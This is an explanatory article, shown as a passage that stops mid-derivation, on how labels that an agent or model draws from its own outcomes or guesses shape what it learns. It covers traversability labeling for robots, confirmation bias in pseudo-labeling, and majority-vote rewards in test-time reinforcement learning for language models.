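# How Labels an Agent Draws from Later Outcomes Distort the Categories It Learns

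## What does it mean for an agent to label its own past?

Machine-learning systems often learn categories from labeled examples. Each example pairs an observation, such as a photograph, with a label that names the observation's category. People have traditionally written the labels by hand, which is slow and expensive, but some systems now produce their own. A robot can drive across a field, record where its wheels slipped, and attach those records to the photographs it took on the way. An image classifier can sort unlabeled pictures and then train on its own answers. A language-model agent, in which the model chooses actions as well as writing text, can look back over a failed task and write a lesson for the next attempt.

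These methods save a lot of labor, and in some tests the resulting models match or beat those trained on human labels. But they also let a system's mistakes into its own training data, where they look the same as correct labels. The amount of harm depends largely on where the labels come from and the rule that produces them.

### The four-step cycle

An agent that labels its own past repeats four steps. It observes its surroundings and stores the observation. It acts. It later observes an outcome, which is whatever follows from the first observation or the action. Finally, it labels the stored observations based on the outcome and retrains its model on them. The retrained model guides the agent's next actions, which determine what it observes next.

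A robot might carry tools around a building site and store photographs of the ground ahead of it. Occasionally a wheel jams. The robot then goes back to the photographs of the ground it crossed just before the jam and labels them hazardous. It labels photographs of the other ground it crossed as safe. Overnight it adds the labeled photographs to its training data and retrains, and the next day it steers around anything that resembles the hazardous ones.

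The robot's target category, the class it learns to recognize so that it can seek or avoid its members, is ground that jams wheels. Its labels only approximate that category. A jam may come from a worn bearing or from a stone that the wheel picked up much earlier, and in either case the robot labels harmless ground hazardous, which is a false positive. A false negative is ground that does jam wheels but that the robot labels safe because it happened to roll over it without trouble. Precision is the share of the cases placed in a category that belong there, so each false positive lowers it. The base rate is how common a category or outcome is among all cases. If gravel covers most of the site, for example, gravel will precede most jams whether or not it causes them. These terms apply to both the labels and the trained model's predictions, and errors in the labels tend to reappear in the predictions.

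Engineers have built working machines that use much the same rule. Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017), in *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, flew a cheap drone into objects 11,500 times in 20 indoor environments. An accelerometer detected the moment of each collision. The researchers used the last frames before the crash as negative examples and the first frames of the flight as positive ones, and ignored the frames in between. In all six test environments, the trained drone flew farther before colliding than one that steered by estimated depth, and in two of them it flew farther than human pilots who saw only the camera image. The designer chooses how many frames count as "just before" a crash, and this choice affects performance. *Collision Replay* (2021) emulated the drone's training task with windows of two to eight steps. The model's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true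 cases that the model finds, fell from 0.85 to 0.62 as the window widened.

Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020), in *BADGR*, trained a small wheeled robot outdoors on data it had labeled itself. The robot wandered for 42 hours under a partly random controller while it stored camera images. Software then used the robot's sensor readings to mark each collision and bumpy stretch in the recordings. A neural network learned to predict these events from an image and a planned sequence of movements. In a new area, the robot at first crashed on every trial, but after three more hours of self-labeled driving there, it reached its goal every time.

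### What each source of labels adds

Self-generated labels come from the model's own guess, from a measured outcome, or from the model's interpretation of an outcome. Surveys of the field use similar divisions. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates signals within the model's computation from feedback that arises in its surroundings, while *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) sorts feedback into textual feedback, internal confidence, external rewards and implicit rewards. Under any of these divisions, it is most useful to ask how much new information about the world a label carries.

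When a system uses a model's prediction as if it were the true label, the prediction is called a pseudo-label, and training a model on labels it produced itself is called self-training. A pseudo-label adds no information beyond what the model and its input already determine. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022) explain in *Self-Training* that a classifier that labels all its unlabeled data at once and then retrains performs exactly as it did before. Self-training methods therefore work in rounds and label only the cases on which the classifier is most confident. Any gain depends on the unlabeled observations, which show where cases cluster and where a boundary between categories might run. If the clusters do not match the categories, the extra data will not help.

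The same limit holds for language models. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, start from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source. Self-training therefore cannot create information that the model lacks. They argue that it can still improve performance by making knowledge the model already has easier to access. Models are often better at judging an answer than at producing one, so a model can sample many answers, pick the one it rates highest and train on that. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes many kinds of internal feedback that require no new contact with the environment, including scores, preferences and written critiques.

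A measured outcome adds information because the world could have turned out otherwise. The wheel might have jammed, but it did not. Kahn and colleagues state a limit on this information as an assumption of BADGR: the robot can learn only about events that it has experienced and that its sensors can measure. The choice of sensor also affects whether the labels are correct. Their laser rangefinder registered tall grass as an obstacle, which would have filled the off-road data with false collisions, so they used a motion sensor to detect collisions off-road.

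Outcomes can also come in degrees. *Fast Traversability Estimation for Wild Visual Navigation* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2023) compares the speed an operator commanded with the speed a legged robot achieved, and treats a close match as a sign of easy ground. The system learned to tell passable from impassable ground after less than five minutes of training in the field. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (Chiu, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) uses wheel slip from 45 kilometers of driving by the Perseverance rover. The rover's planners kept it away from bad ground, so it seldom slipped badly, and the data contain few examples of the terrain that matters most. Chiu and colleagues trained their model to rank ground by how much the wheels slipped, because a model trained to predict the amount directly would learn mostly from the abundant easy ground.

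An outcome seldom reveals its cause, so the agent has to interpret it. An agent that fails at step 15 of a task may have made the decisive error at step 3, as *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) points out. Language-model agents often fill the gap with a written explanation. The outcome may be new information, but the explanation is another guess by the model. Such guesses can be useful. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a small model only on its own accounts of its programming attempts, and its solve rate on a benchmark of unseen software problems rose from 44.2% to 49.2%. But an explanation can also turn a chance failure into a standing rule, as Nakayashiki (2026) found in *Lessons from Luck*. In some designs, the agent has to guess the outcome too. *Routed Continual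 Learning* (2026) describes a memory method in which the model judges from its own record whether it succeeded, without access to the true score, and then writes a lesson based on that judgment.

The building-site robot mixes two of these sources. Its wheel sensor measures a jam. The claim that the ground just before the jam was to blame is an interpretation, one that the designer fixed in advance and that the robot applies every time. (Goal relabeling in reinforcement learning, which rewrites the aim of a past attempt to fit what the attempt achieved, also pairs a measured result with a fixed rule for reading it.)

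### One driving record, three labeling rules

To find out how much the rule matters, a researcher can hold the driving record constant and change only the way of turning it into labels. Bonilla, Boisvert and colleagues (2026), in *FLINT*, did this for traversability, which is whether a particular robot can safely cross a patch of ground. They took 104,083 video frames of off-road driving from a public dataset and trained three models on them. All three used the same image-processing network, which the researchers left unchanged, with a small trainable component on top. The labels came from three rules:

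- The trajectory rule marks the strip that the wheels covered over the next two seconds as traversable. It samples untraversable points from beyond a margin around that strip.
- The SAM3 rule uses a program of that name to divide the image into surfaces and objects such as dirt trail, grass and trees. If a surface overlaps the driven strip by at least 5%, the whole surface counts as traversable. Sky counts as untraversable, and everything else stays unlabeled.
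- The STEGO rule groups patches of the image by visual similarity and labels each group by its overlap with the driven strip.

A fourth model, with the same architecture, learned from 2,952 hand-labeled images. Each of the four then steered a Clearpath Husky, a four-wheeled research robot, over the same route of about 1.1 kilometers on the same day with the same path planner. Bonilla and colleagues counted how often the operator had to take over. They also tested the models offline on human-labeled images that none of the models had trained on. The offline score in the table below is the probability that a model rates a random traversable point above a random untraversable one, so 0.5 is chance.

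| Source of labels | Interventions | Autonomy | Longest stretch without intervention | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM3 rule | 3 | 99.0% | 398 m | 0.956 |
| STEGO rule | 3 | 97.7% | 810 m | 0.948 |
| Human labels | 7 | 96.3% | 280 m | 0.985 |
| Trajectory rule | 8 | 87.5% | 197 m | 0.639 |

Two of the self-labeled models needed fewer interventions than the human-labeled one, and the third needed the most. Since the three learned from the same drives, the gap between them must come from the labeling rules. Bonilla and colleagues attribute the third model's weak result to its trajectory rule, which never extends the label from the driven strip to the rest of the same surface. In an open field, the rule marks the grass under the wheels as traversable and samples the same kind of grass a few meters away as untraversable, so a model cannot learn a sensible boundary from its labels.

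The SAM3 and STEGO models rank ground almost equally well. At a fixed cut-off, however, the area that the SAM3 model marks as traversable overlaps far more with the human annotation (0.749, against 0.418 for STEGO), a difference that the intervention counts don't show. A labeling rule can therefore teach a model which ground is better and still leave the boundary of the category in the wrong place.

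The evidence that self-labeling beats human labeling is weaker. Each model drove the route only once, and two models with the same true intervention rate would split ten interventions seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. The counts also include takeovers in which the model judged the ground correctly but the planner could not manage a sharp turn. The human-labeled model was trained on about 3,000 images, a small fraction of what the others received. Bonilla and colleagues write that the field ranking matches the offline one, but their offline results put the human-labeled model first on every measure. That test probably favored the human-labeled model because its training labels followed the same convention as the test labels.

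### Ground that the robot never crossed

The SAM3 rule leaves most undriven ground unlabeled because a robot that passes a patch of grass once without driving on it has learned nothing about whether it could have. Labeling such ground untraversable is still very tempting, because driving records contain so few real failures. *Scene-Agnostic Traversability Labeling and Estimation via a Multimodal Self-supervised Framework* (2025) notes that a robot cannot safely drive over dangerous ground to collect examples of it.

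Several systems have labeled undriven ground as untraversable, with mixed results. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *SyNeT* that such labels often cover ground that is ambiguous or passable. In the Mars study, a method that labeled ground this way had higher precision than the model of Chiu and colleagues but scored substantially lower on every other measure. The system built by Frey and colleagues also assumes that undriven ground is untraversable, but gives the assumption little weight where the ground resembles something the robot has already crossed. Kim and colleagues instead used an image generator to add obstacles such as logs, boxes and people to real photographs, which yields negative examples without any crashes. Leaving undriven ground unlabeled can make negative examples scarce, and the SAM3 model in FLINT trained on hardly any confirmed examples of impassable ground.

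Even a correct label holds only for the machine that produced it. Bonilla and colleagues give the example of a robot that can flatten brush and so labels it traversable. A smaller robot trained on those labels will also judge brush traversable, even though it can't flatten it. Their own experiment has the same mismatch. They describe the field result as a success for labels that the deployed robot had collected itself, but the training data came from *TartanDrive 2.0*, for which Sivaprakasam, Maheshwari and colleagues (2024) had people drive a Yamaha all-terrain vehicle by remote control at up to 15 meters per second. The deployed robot, a Husky, is much smaller and slower, so its labels reflect what the larger vehicle could cross and where people chose to drive it.

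The transfer worked well enough on the test route. Hindel, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Online Robot-Agnostic Traversability Estimation for Open-World Environments*, also report that some of what one robot learns about terrain carries over to robots that move differently. But when two robots differ in what they can cross, a label that is right for the first can be wrong for the second, and more driving by the first will not correct it.

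## Why does a model trained on its own guesses grow surer of its mistakes?

A robot that leaves undriven ground unlabeled ends up with many photographs it cannot use directly. The easiest way to use them is self-training, in which the model trains on its own guesses. This often improves the model. But when a guess is wrong, training on it makes the model more confident in the error, and the updated model then makes the next round of guesses, a cycle called a confirmation loop.

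### The algorithm

The basic procedure, as Amini and colleagues set it out, has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labeled examples.
2. Use it to predict a class for every unlabeled example, along with a confidence score.
3. Take the examples whose score passes a threshold, give them the predicted class as a pseudo-label, and move them into the training set.
4. Train a new classifier on the labeled and pseudo-labeled examples together.
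5. Return to step 2, and stop when no unlabeled examples remain or none passes the threshold.

In step 4, the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) treats a pseudo-label the same as a human label. The designer can weight the pseudo-labeled examples only as a group. Once an example is in the training set, the basic algorithm never rechecks its pseudo-label.

Self-training is one of the oldest methods in semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. In 1995 David Yarowsky used a version of it to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) traces its use in deep learning for images to *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013). Lee replaced separate rounds of labeling and training with relabeling at every update, when the network assigns each unlabeled image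 the class it rates most probable. Because early guesses are poor, Lee gave the unlabeled images no weight at first and then gradually increased their weight. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method reduced the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03% with 600 labeled images.

### What a wrong label does to the model

A classifier computes a score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the labeled class. The gradient of this loss, meaning its rate of change with respect to each logit, is p − 1 for the labeled class and the class's own probability for every other class. Training moves each logit opposite to its gradient. Since p is less than 1, this always raises the labeled class's logit and lowers the others.

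Training on a human label is ordinary learning. With a pseudo-label, the labeled class is whichever class the model already ranks first, and the calculation is the same whether or not that class is correct.

Suppose a photograph shows mud, but the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to gravel, 0.3 to mud and 0.1 to grass. The pseudo-label is gravel, so the gradient on the gravel logit is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The table shows the effect of one training step, with a step size of 1 applied directly to the logits.

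| Class | Probability before | Gradient with pseudo-label "gravel" | Probability after one step | Gradient with true label "mud" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.74 | +0.60 |
| Mud | 0.30 | +0.30 | 0.18 | −0.70 |
| Grass | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0.07 | +0.10 |

After about a dozen such steps, the model gives gravel a probability above 0.95. Each step is smaller than the last but in the same direction, so only other training examples can reverse the trend. In a real network, the examples share the same weights, so a step on one photograph also shifts the predictions for similar ones. This can spread the errors from a few wrong labels, but it also allows correct labels to repair them.

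Human labels strongly correct confident errors. If the model gives gravel a probability of 0.95 on a photograph of mud, a human label of "mud" pushes the gravel logit down with a strength of 0.95, while a pseudo-label of "gravel" pushes it up with a strength of 0.05. One human label therefore offsets 19 pseudo-labels on photographs that look the same to the model. But when human labels are scarce, there may be none for photographs like this one.

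Lee reported the growing confidence as a benefit. The entropy of the network's predictions, which is zero when the network is certain, fell from 0.0349 to 0.0067 on the unlabeled digits. Lee argued that lowering entropy moves the boundaries between classes into the gaps between clusters, but entropy also falls when the network becomes certain of wrong answers.

### Measuring the damage

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this failure directly in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* and did much to establish its name, confirmation bias. They define it as overfitting to the network's own incorrect pseudo-labels. They credit the term to earlier work, including Tarvainen and Valpola's *Mean teachers are better role models* (2017).

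The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, with all but 500 or 4,000 of the labels hidden. A 13-layer network trained briefly on the labeled images, then labeled the rest itself and updated these pseudo-labels after each pass through the data. The pseudo-labels were soft, meaning that they kept the network's probabilities for all ten classes instead of only the top class. Training on soft labels alone would barely change the network, because each target nearly equals the current prediction. But the training loss also penalized uncertain predictions, which again favors whichever class the network already rates most likely.

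Arazo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, mixup, blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion, which discourages extreme confidence. The second sets a minimum number of human-labeled images in each batch, the group of 100 images that the network processes before each update. With 500 labels, an ordinary batch contained only about one such image. The table gives error rates on held-out images.

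| Training method | 500 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labeled images per batch | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| Mixup | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both remedies | 13.68% | 6.90% |

The same network trained on the labeled images alone had a test error of 43.64% with 500 labels and 19.26% with 4,000. Plain pseudo-labeling thus helped a lot with 4,000 labels but seems to have done harm with 500. The comparison at 500 labels is rough, because the labels-only network was also trained with extra image alterations and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

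Arazo and colleagues also tracked how certain the network was on the images it got wrong. Under plain pseudo-labeling, this certainty rose sharply during training, as expected from the gradient argument, and the remedies reduced it. The remedies worked less well on a different network with 500 labels. The error there was 29.50% with both remedies, and adding dropout and random color changes lowered it to 10.94%.

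The harm grows disproportionately as labels become scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) compared training runs with 20, 10, 5 and 2 labels per class and reports that the accuracy of the final pseudo-labels dropped abruptly at the low end. Adding better pseudo-labels early in training helped more than adding them late.

Later methods changed how the model learns from a pseudo-label. In *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020), the network first predicts the class of a lightly altered image, such as a flipped or shifted one. If the top class has a probability of at least 0.95, it becomes the pseudo-label, and the network is trained to predict that label from a heavily distorted copy of the same image. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, FixMatch had an error rate of 5.07%, against 49.78% for pseudo-labeling alone. Sohn and colleagues define pseudo-labeling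 as including a confidence threshold, so the threshold alone cannot explain the difference. They consider the distortion crucial. It adds information from outside the model, namely the designer's knowledge that the distortion leaves the class unchanged. If the pseudo-label is wrong, however, the network learns to repeat the error on the distorted copies.

### Strong classes improve and weak ones disappear

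Average accuracy can rise while accuracy on some classes falls. In *Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) started with a network already trained on a large image collection, then trained it with FixMatch on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using four labeled images per class. Average accuracy rose from 48.2% with labels alone to 53.1% with FixMatch. Over the same training, accuracy on some classes rose from 60% to 80%, while on others it fell from 15% to zero. The 20 worst classes ended with an average accuracy of 1.0%.

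Chen and colleagues divide the cause into two parts. Data bias is present before self-training begins. Four images are a small sample, and if those of one class happen to be unusual, the model draws the boundary of that class in the wrong place. When the researchers picked a different four images, the same class could go from very low accuracy to very high. The features that the network learned in its earlier training also favor some classes over others. Training bias is what self-training adds. For a class that the model already recognizes well, most pseudo-labels are correct and training on them helps. For a class that it recognizes badly, most are wrong, and each round makes the class harder to recover. (The number of pseudo-labels that each class receives becomes skewed too, which is a problem of base rates.)

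Debiased Self-Training deals with each bias separately. To reduce training bias, it splits the last stage of the network into two parts, called heads. One head produces the pseudo-labels and trains only on human labels. The other trains on the pseudo-labels, and the researchers discard it afterwards. Both heads use the same underlying features, so the pseudo-labels can still improve those features without directly training the head that makes the next guesses. To reduce data bias, the method trains a third head to classify the labeled images correctly while giving the unlabeled images classes that differ from their current pseudo-labels as much as possible. It then adjusts the features until even this worst-case head classifies the unlabeled images in line with the pseudo-labels.

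Separate heads raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 53.1% to 60.6%, and the worst-case head raised it further to 70.4%. Average accuracy on the 20 worst classes reached 34.5%. A variant in which two heads supplied pseudo-labels to each other averaged only 53.4%, so a second source of labels helped little when each head still trained on guesses.

### Why self-training often works

With enough labels and a suitable method, self-training can produce a very accurate model. Kage and colleagues list a 2025 method that reaches 96.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* how a model can become more accurate than the pseudo-labels it learned from.

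Their explanation relies on neighbors. Two examples are neighbors if small changes, such as a shift or a distortion, can turn them into nearly the same image. The expansion condition requires any small group of examples from a class to have a neighborhood within that class several times larger than the group. A second condition, separation, requires that examples from different classes are seldom neighbors. Training must also penalize the model for giving neighbors different labels, as FixMatch does by training the model to make matching predictions on two versions of an image.

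Suppose a model has mislabeled ten photographs of wet gravel as mud but correctly labeled 30 neighboring photographs as gravel. A model that treats neighbors alike must give all 40 the same label. Gravel fits the pseudo-labels better because it contradicts only ten of them, whereas mud contradicts 30, so choosing the better fit corrects the ten errors.

Wei and colleagues prove a limit on the remaining error. The guarantee requires that fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels in every class are wrong, and that the expansion factor c is greater than 3. The new model's error is then at most

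2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ,

where μ is the share of examples that lie so close to another class that a small change can take them across the boundary. With c = 6 and μ = 0, pseudo-labels that are wrong 10% of the time yield a model that is wrong at most 4% of the time. If μ is 1%, the limit rises to 6.4%. As c approaches 3, the first term approaches the original error and the guaranteed improvement disappears.

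The conditions can fail in several ways. The ten gravel photographs might come from a flooded corner of the site that looks like nowhere else, so their only neighbors are one another. If all ten are labeled mud, no neighbor's pseudo-label contradicts the error, and it stays. If wet gravel and mud look nearly identical, separation fails, and training the model to treat neighbors alike can spread a wrong label from one class to the other. A class may also start with too many errors. The classes whose accuracy Chen and colleagues saw fall to zero began at about 15%, far too low for the guarantee to apply. In such a class most neighbors have wrong labels, so the same process that repairs errors elsewhere tends to remove the few correct labels.

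Whether a model copies its teacher's errors also depends on the type of model. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) studies a strong model that learns from a weaker one's labels. It concludes that the strong model corrects errors when it cannot reproduce them without making others. In one example, a crude rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A classifier that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly using those two words, and it learns nothing more. A classifier built on a language model's representation of whole sentences does better than the rule that taught it. In plain self-training, the student has the same features as the teacher, so it can copy the teacher's errors without making others, unless something such as distortion makes copying harder.

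Lang and colleagues also show how to check expansion on a finite sample, and they found evidence for it in experiments they describe as limited in scope. An engineer with few labels cannot easily run this check, because identifying the wrong pseudo-labels requires true labels.

### What a confidence threshold can and cannot stop

A confidence threshold is the most common defense against bad pseudo-labels. It keeps out uncertain guesses, which are wrong more often, and delays the use of unlabeled data until the model has learned something. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that FixMatch uses a fixed threshold, while its successors FlexMatch and FreeMatch adjust theirs by class or as training proceeds. Adjusting the threshold by class helps guesses for weaker classes pass it. In the CIFAR-100 tests by Chen and colleagues, FlexMatch reached 63.4%,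 about ten points more than FixMatch.

A confidence threshold accepts confident errors as easily as confident correct answers. Amini and colleagues warn that a very high threshold relies too heavily on confidence scores, which may be biased by a small labeled sample. Confidence also rises during training, so an error that falls below the threshold in one round may pass in a later one as the model trains on similar examples. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, FixMatch used a threshold of at least 0.7 and accepted more than 70% of the unlabeled images on average, but the accuracy of its pseudo-labels kept falling and ended below 60%.

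A stricter threshold also leaves fewer pseudo-labels to train on. *Barely-Supervised Learning* (2021) raised FixMatch's threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 and 0.995 in tests with 40 or 80 labels. The pseudo-labels became more accurate, but so few remained that the final model was no better. Even accurate pseudo-labels may add little to what the model has already learned. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification* (2026), pseudo-labels for cloud photographs were between 94.6% and 97.7% accurate at a threshold of 0.95. Most were for clouds the model could already classify, and few were for the types it still confused, such as stratocumulus and cumulonimbus.

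Pooling the guesses of several different models can work better than filtering the guesses of one. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, using large vision models pretrained on millions of images and six datasets, each with two different amounts of labeled data. One model, CLIP, averaged 55.7% accuracy after training on the labeled images alone. Its average fell to 53.7% with FixMatch and to 54.7% with one round of self-training on all of the model's own guesses. The effect of self-training varied widely between datasets. With the fewest labels, it raised accuracy on satellite images from 59.5% to 64.1% but reduced it on photographs of scenes from 60.7% to 49.2%.

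When Zhang and colleagues instead averaged the labels chosen by several models, again with no threshold, CLIP reached 60.5%. The models had similar overall accuracy but made different mistakes, so when one chose a wrong label, the others could often outvote it. That variety is harder to obtain when a language model chooses among its own answers, because all the votes come from a single model.

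## What happens when a language model rewards its own most common answer?

A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. If the question has one short answer, such as a number, a program can ask it many times, count the answers and keep the most common one, which is often more accurate than a single answer. Test-time reinforcement learning is a form of self-training that also trains the model, using its own most common answer as the pseudo-label.

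In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. For math problems, the reward usually depends on a known right answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used a vote instead. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model answers a question 64 times. Each complete attempt, with its reasoning and final answer, is a rollout.
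2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Every rollout that ends in this answer receives a reward of 1, and every other rollout receives 0. This is the majority-vote reward.
4. The training algorithm takes 32 of the rollouts and compares each reward with the average for that question. It then makes the rollouts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.
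5. The updated model answers the next questions, which produces the next labels.

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on a benchmark's questions, without the answers, and then tested it on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of single answers that were correct before and after training. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard high-school competition problems, MATH-500 is a broader set of 500 math problems, and GPQA covers graduate-level science.

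| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own most common answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy almost as much as training it on the true answers. Gains were smaller on harder problems. A smaller math model gained 45 points on the easiest of the five MATH-500 difficulty levels and 17 on the hardest, although it started from similar accuracy on both. Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME 2024.

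### Correct rewards from a wrong label

At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the right label for only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the label, even if the label is also wrong.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12. Of ten rollouts, three end in 15, two end in 12, and the other five each end in a different wrong number. 15 becomes the label because it is the most common answer. The last two columns of the table show each reward minus the average reward for the question. This difference determines how training changes the model.

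| Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer | Push from the vote | Push from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (wrong) | 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.7 | −0.2 |
| 12 (right) | 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| Other wrong numbers | 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

In the example, half of the rewards are correct, and that share rises as the wrong answers become more scattered, as in the AIME run, where the most common answer made up only 16.6% of all answers at first. But the correct rewards in the example all go to the scattered wrong numbers, and training still makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely. A high share of correct rewards therefore does not by itself explain why the method works.

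Wu, Tan and colleagues report in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority, so they lose the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a majority vote discards everything the minority answers could have contributed.

### When more votes make the label worse

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the errors in these labels into population-majority bias and finite-rollout variation. Population-majority bias occurs when the model's most likely answer is wrong, so the vote would choose it even with unlimited rollouts. Finite-rollout variation occurs when the most likely answer loses by chance because the vote uses few rollouts. Adding rollouts reduces only the second kind of error.

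Their analysis covers questions with two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that one rollout is right, and let m be the number of votes, which is odd so that there are no ties. The chance that the vote goes against the model's most likely answer is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²).

If ρ is above one half, the most likely answer is right, and the chance of a wrong label is at most this expression. If ρ is below one half, the most likely answer is wrong, so the label is right only when the vote produces a different answer. The chance of a wrong label is then at least 1 minus the expression.

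For a model that is right 40% of the time, (ρ − ½)² is 0.01. With 33 votes the expression is exp(−0.66), or about 0.52, so the label is wrong at least 48% of the time. With 101 votes it is exp(−2.02), or about 0.13, and the minimum rises to 87%. These lower bounds are loose, so the table gives the exact chances from the binomial distribution, both for this model and for one that is right 60% of the time.

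| Votes | Right 40% of the time: minimum chance of a wrong label | Right 40% of the time: exact chance | Right 60% of the time: exact chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 60% | 40% |
| 33 | 48% | 88% | 12% |
| 101 | 87% | 98% | 2% |

Voting thus magnifies whatever tendency the model already has. Math problems usually have many possible answers, so a right answer can win with far fewer than half the votes.

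Wang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the trained model's expected loss. The limit is the sum of the model's loss on its own pseudo-labels, the share of questions on which its most likely answer is wrong, and two terms for having too few votes and too few questions. The last two terms shrink with more votes and questions, but the share of questions it gets wrong this way does not. The model generally cannot detect these errors without outside information, because a strong majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

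This analysis treats the model as fixed, but each update changes the model that generates the next votes. Rewarding a common wrong answer makes it more common, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates a case in which such an answer's share of the vote grows from round to round. Once every rollout gives the same answer, all the rewards are equal and none is above average, so the question no longer changes the model. The error then remains unless training on other questions removes it.

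### A run that ended in unanimous error

Wang and colleagues saw Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, collapse completely when they trained it on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Only 0.8% of its answers were right at the start, and almost none of its labels were right throughout the run. The share of rollouts that gave the most common answer rose steadily and approached one, while accuracy fell to zero.

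Wang and colleagues tried majority-vote rewards on 30 combinations of five models and six benchmarks. Accuracy rose in 23, fell in four and collapsed in three. Two of the collapses were on AIME 2025, where the models had started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy. The third was by a Llama model on math questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. They scored each run at its end, so a run that improved early and then collapsed would count as a collapse.

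They also tested their own method, which makes more cautious updates when the vote is close. A close vote is more likely to change if the model answers again, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) also warns that voting can amplify noise when agreement is weak. With the cautious method, Llama did not collapse on MMLU-Pro, but the same two AIME 2025 runs still did. This fits their analysis, since caution about close votes cannot correct an answer that is both wrong and popular. But the method also uses a different training algorithm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of caution.

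### Why wrong labels can still produce the right update

After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were right 83.4% of the time on MATH-500, while a vote among 64 answers from the original model was right on 66.4% of the problems. If training had only taught the model to give its original most common answer to each question, its accuracy could not have exceeded that of the vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that the extra accuracy comes from how the questions in a batch combine into one update.

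In three models, Wilson and colleagues measured how much questions affect one another through the shared weights. In batches of 64 or more questions, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. They also examined 76 training questions whose voted label was wrong, and estimated that the update from the whole batch still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them.

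To study the combined effect, they compare the majority-vote update with the update that true labels would have produced from the same rollouts:

majority-vote update = (1 − β) × true-label update + misdirection.

The shrinkage β is the fraction of the true-label update that is missing from the majority-vote update. Misdirection is the part of the majority-vote update at right angles to the true-label update. Shrinkage acts much like a lower learning rate, while misdirection changes what the model learns.

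How much misdirection remains depends on whether the errors push the model in the same direction. A hundred equal steps in unrelated directions take a walker only about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction take the walker the full distance. Label errors are coherent if they push the model in the same direction across many questions. Wilson and colleagues derive a formula for R, the size of the misdirection relative to the true-label update:

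R² = ε × (s_e² / s_g²) × (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

Here ε is the share of questions with a wrong label, and B is the number of questions in the batch. An error's push has typical size s_e, and a true label's push has typical size s_g. The average alignment of pushes across pairs of questions is ρ_e for errors and ρ_g for true labels, where zero means no shared direction.

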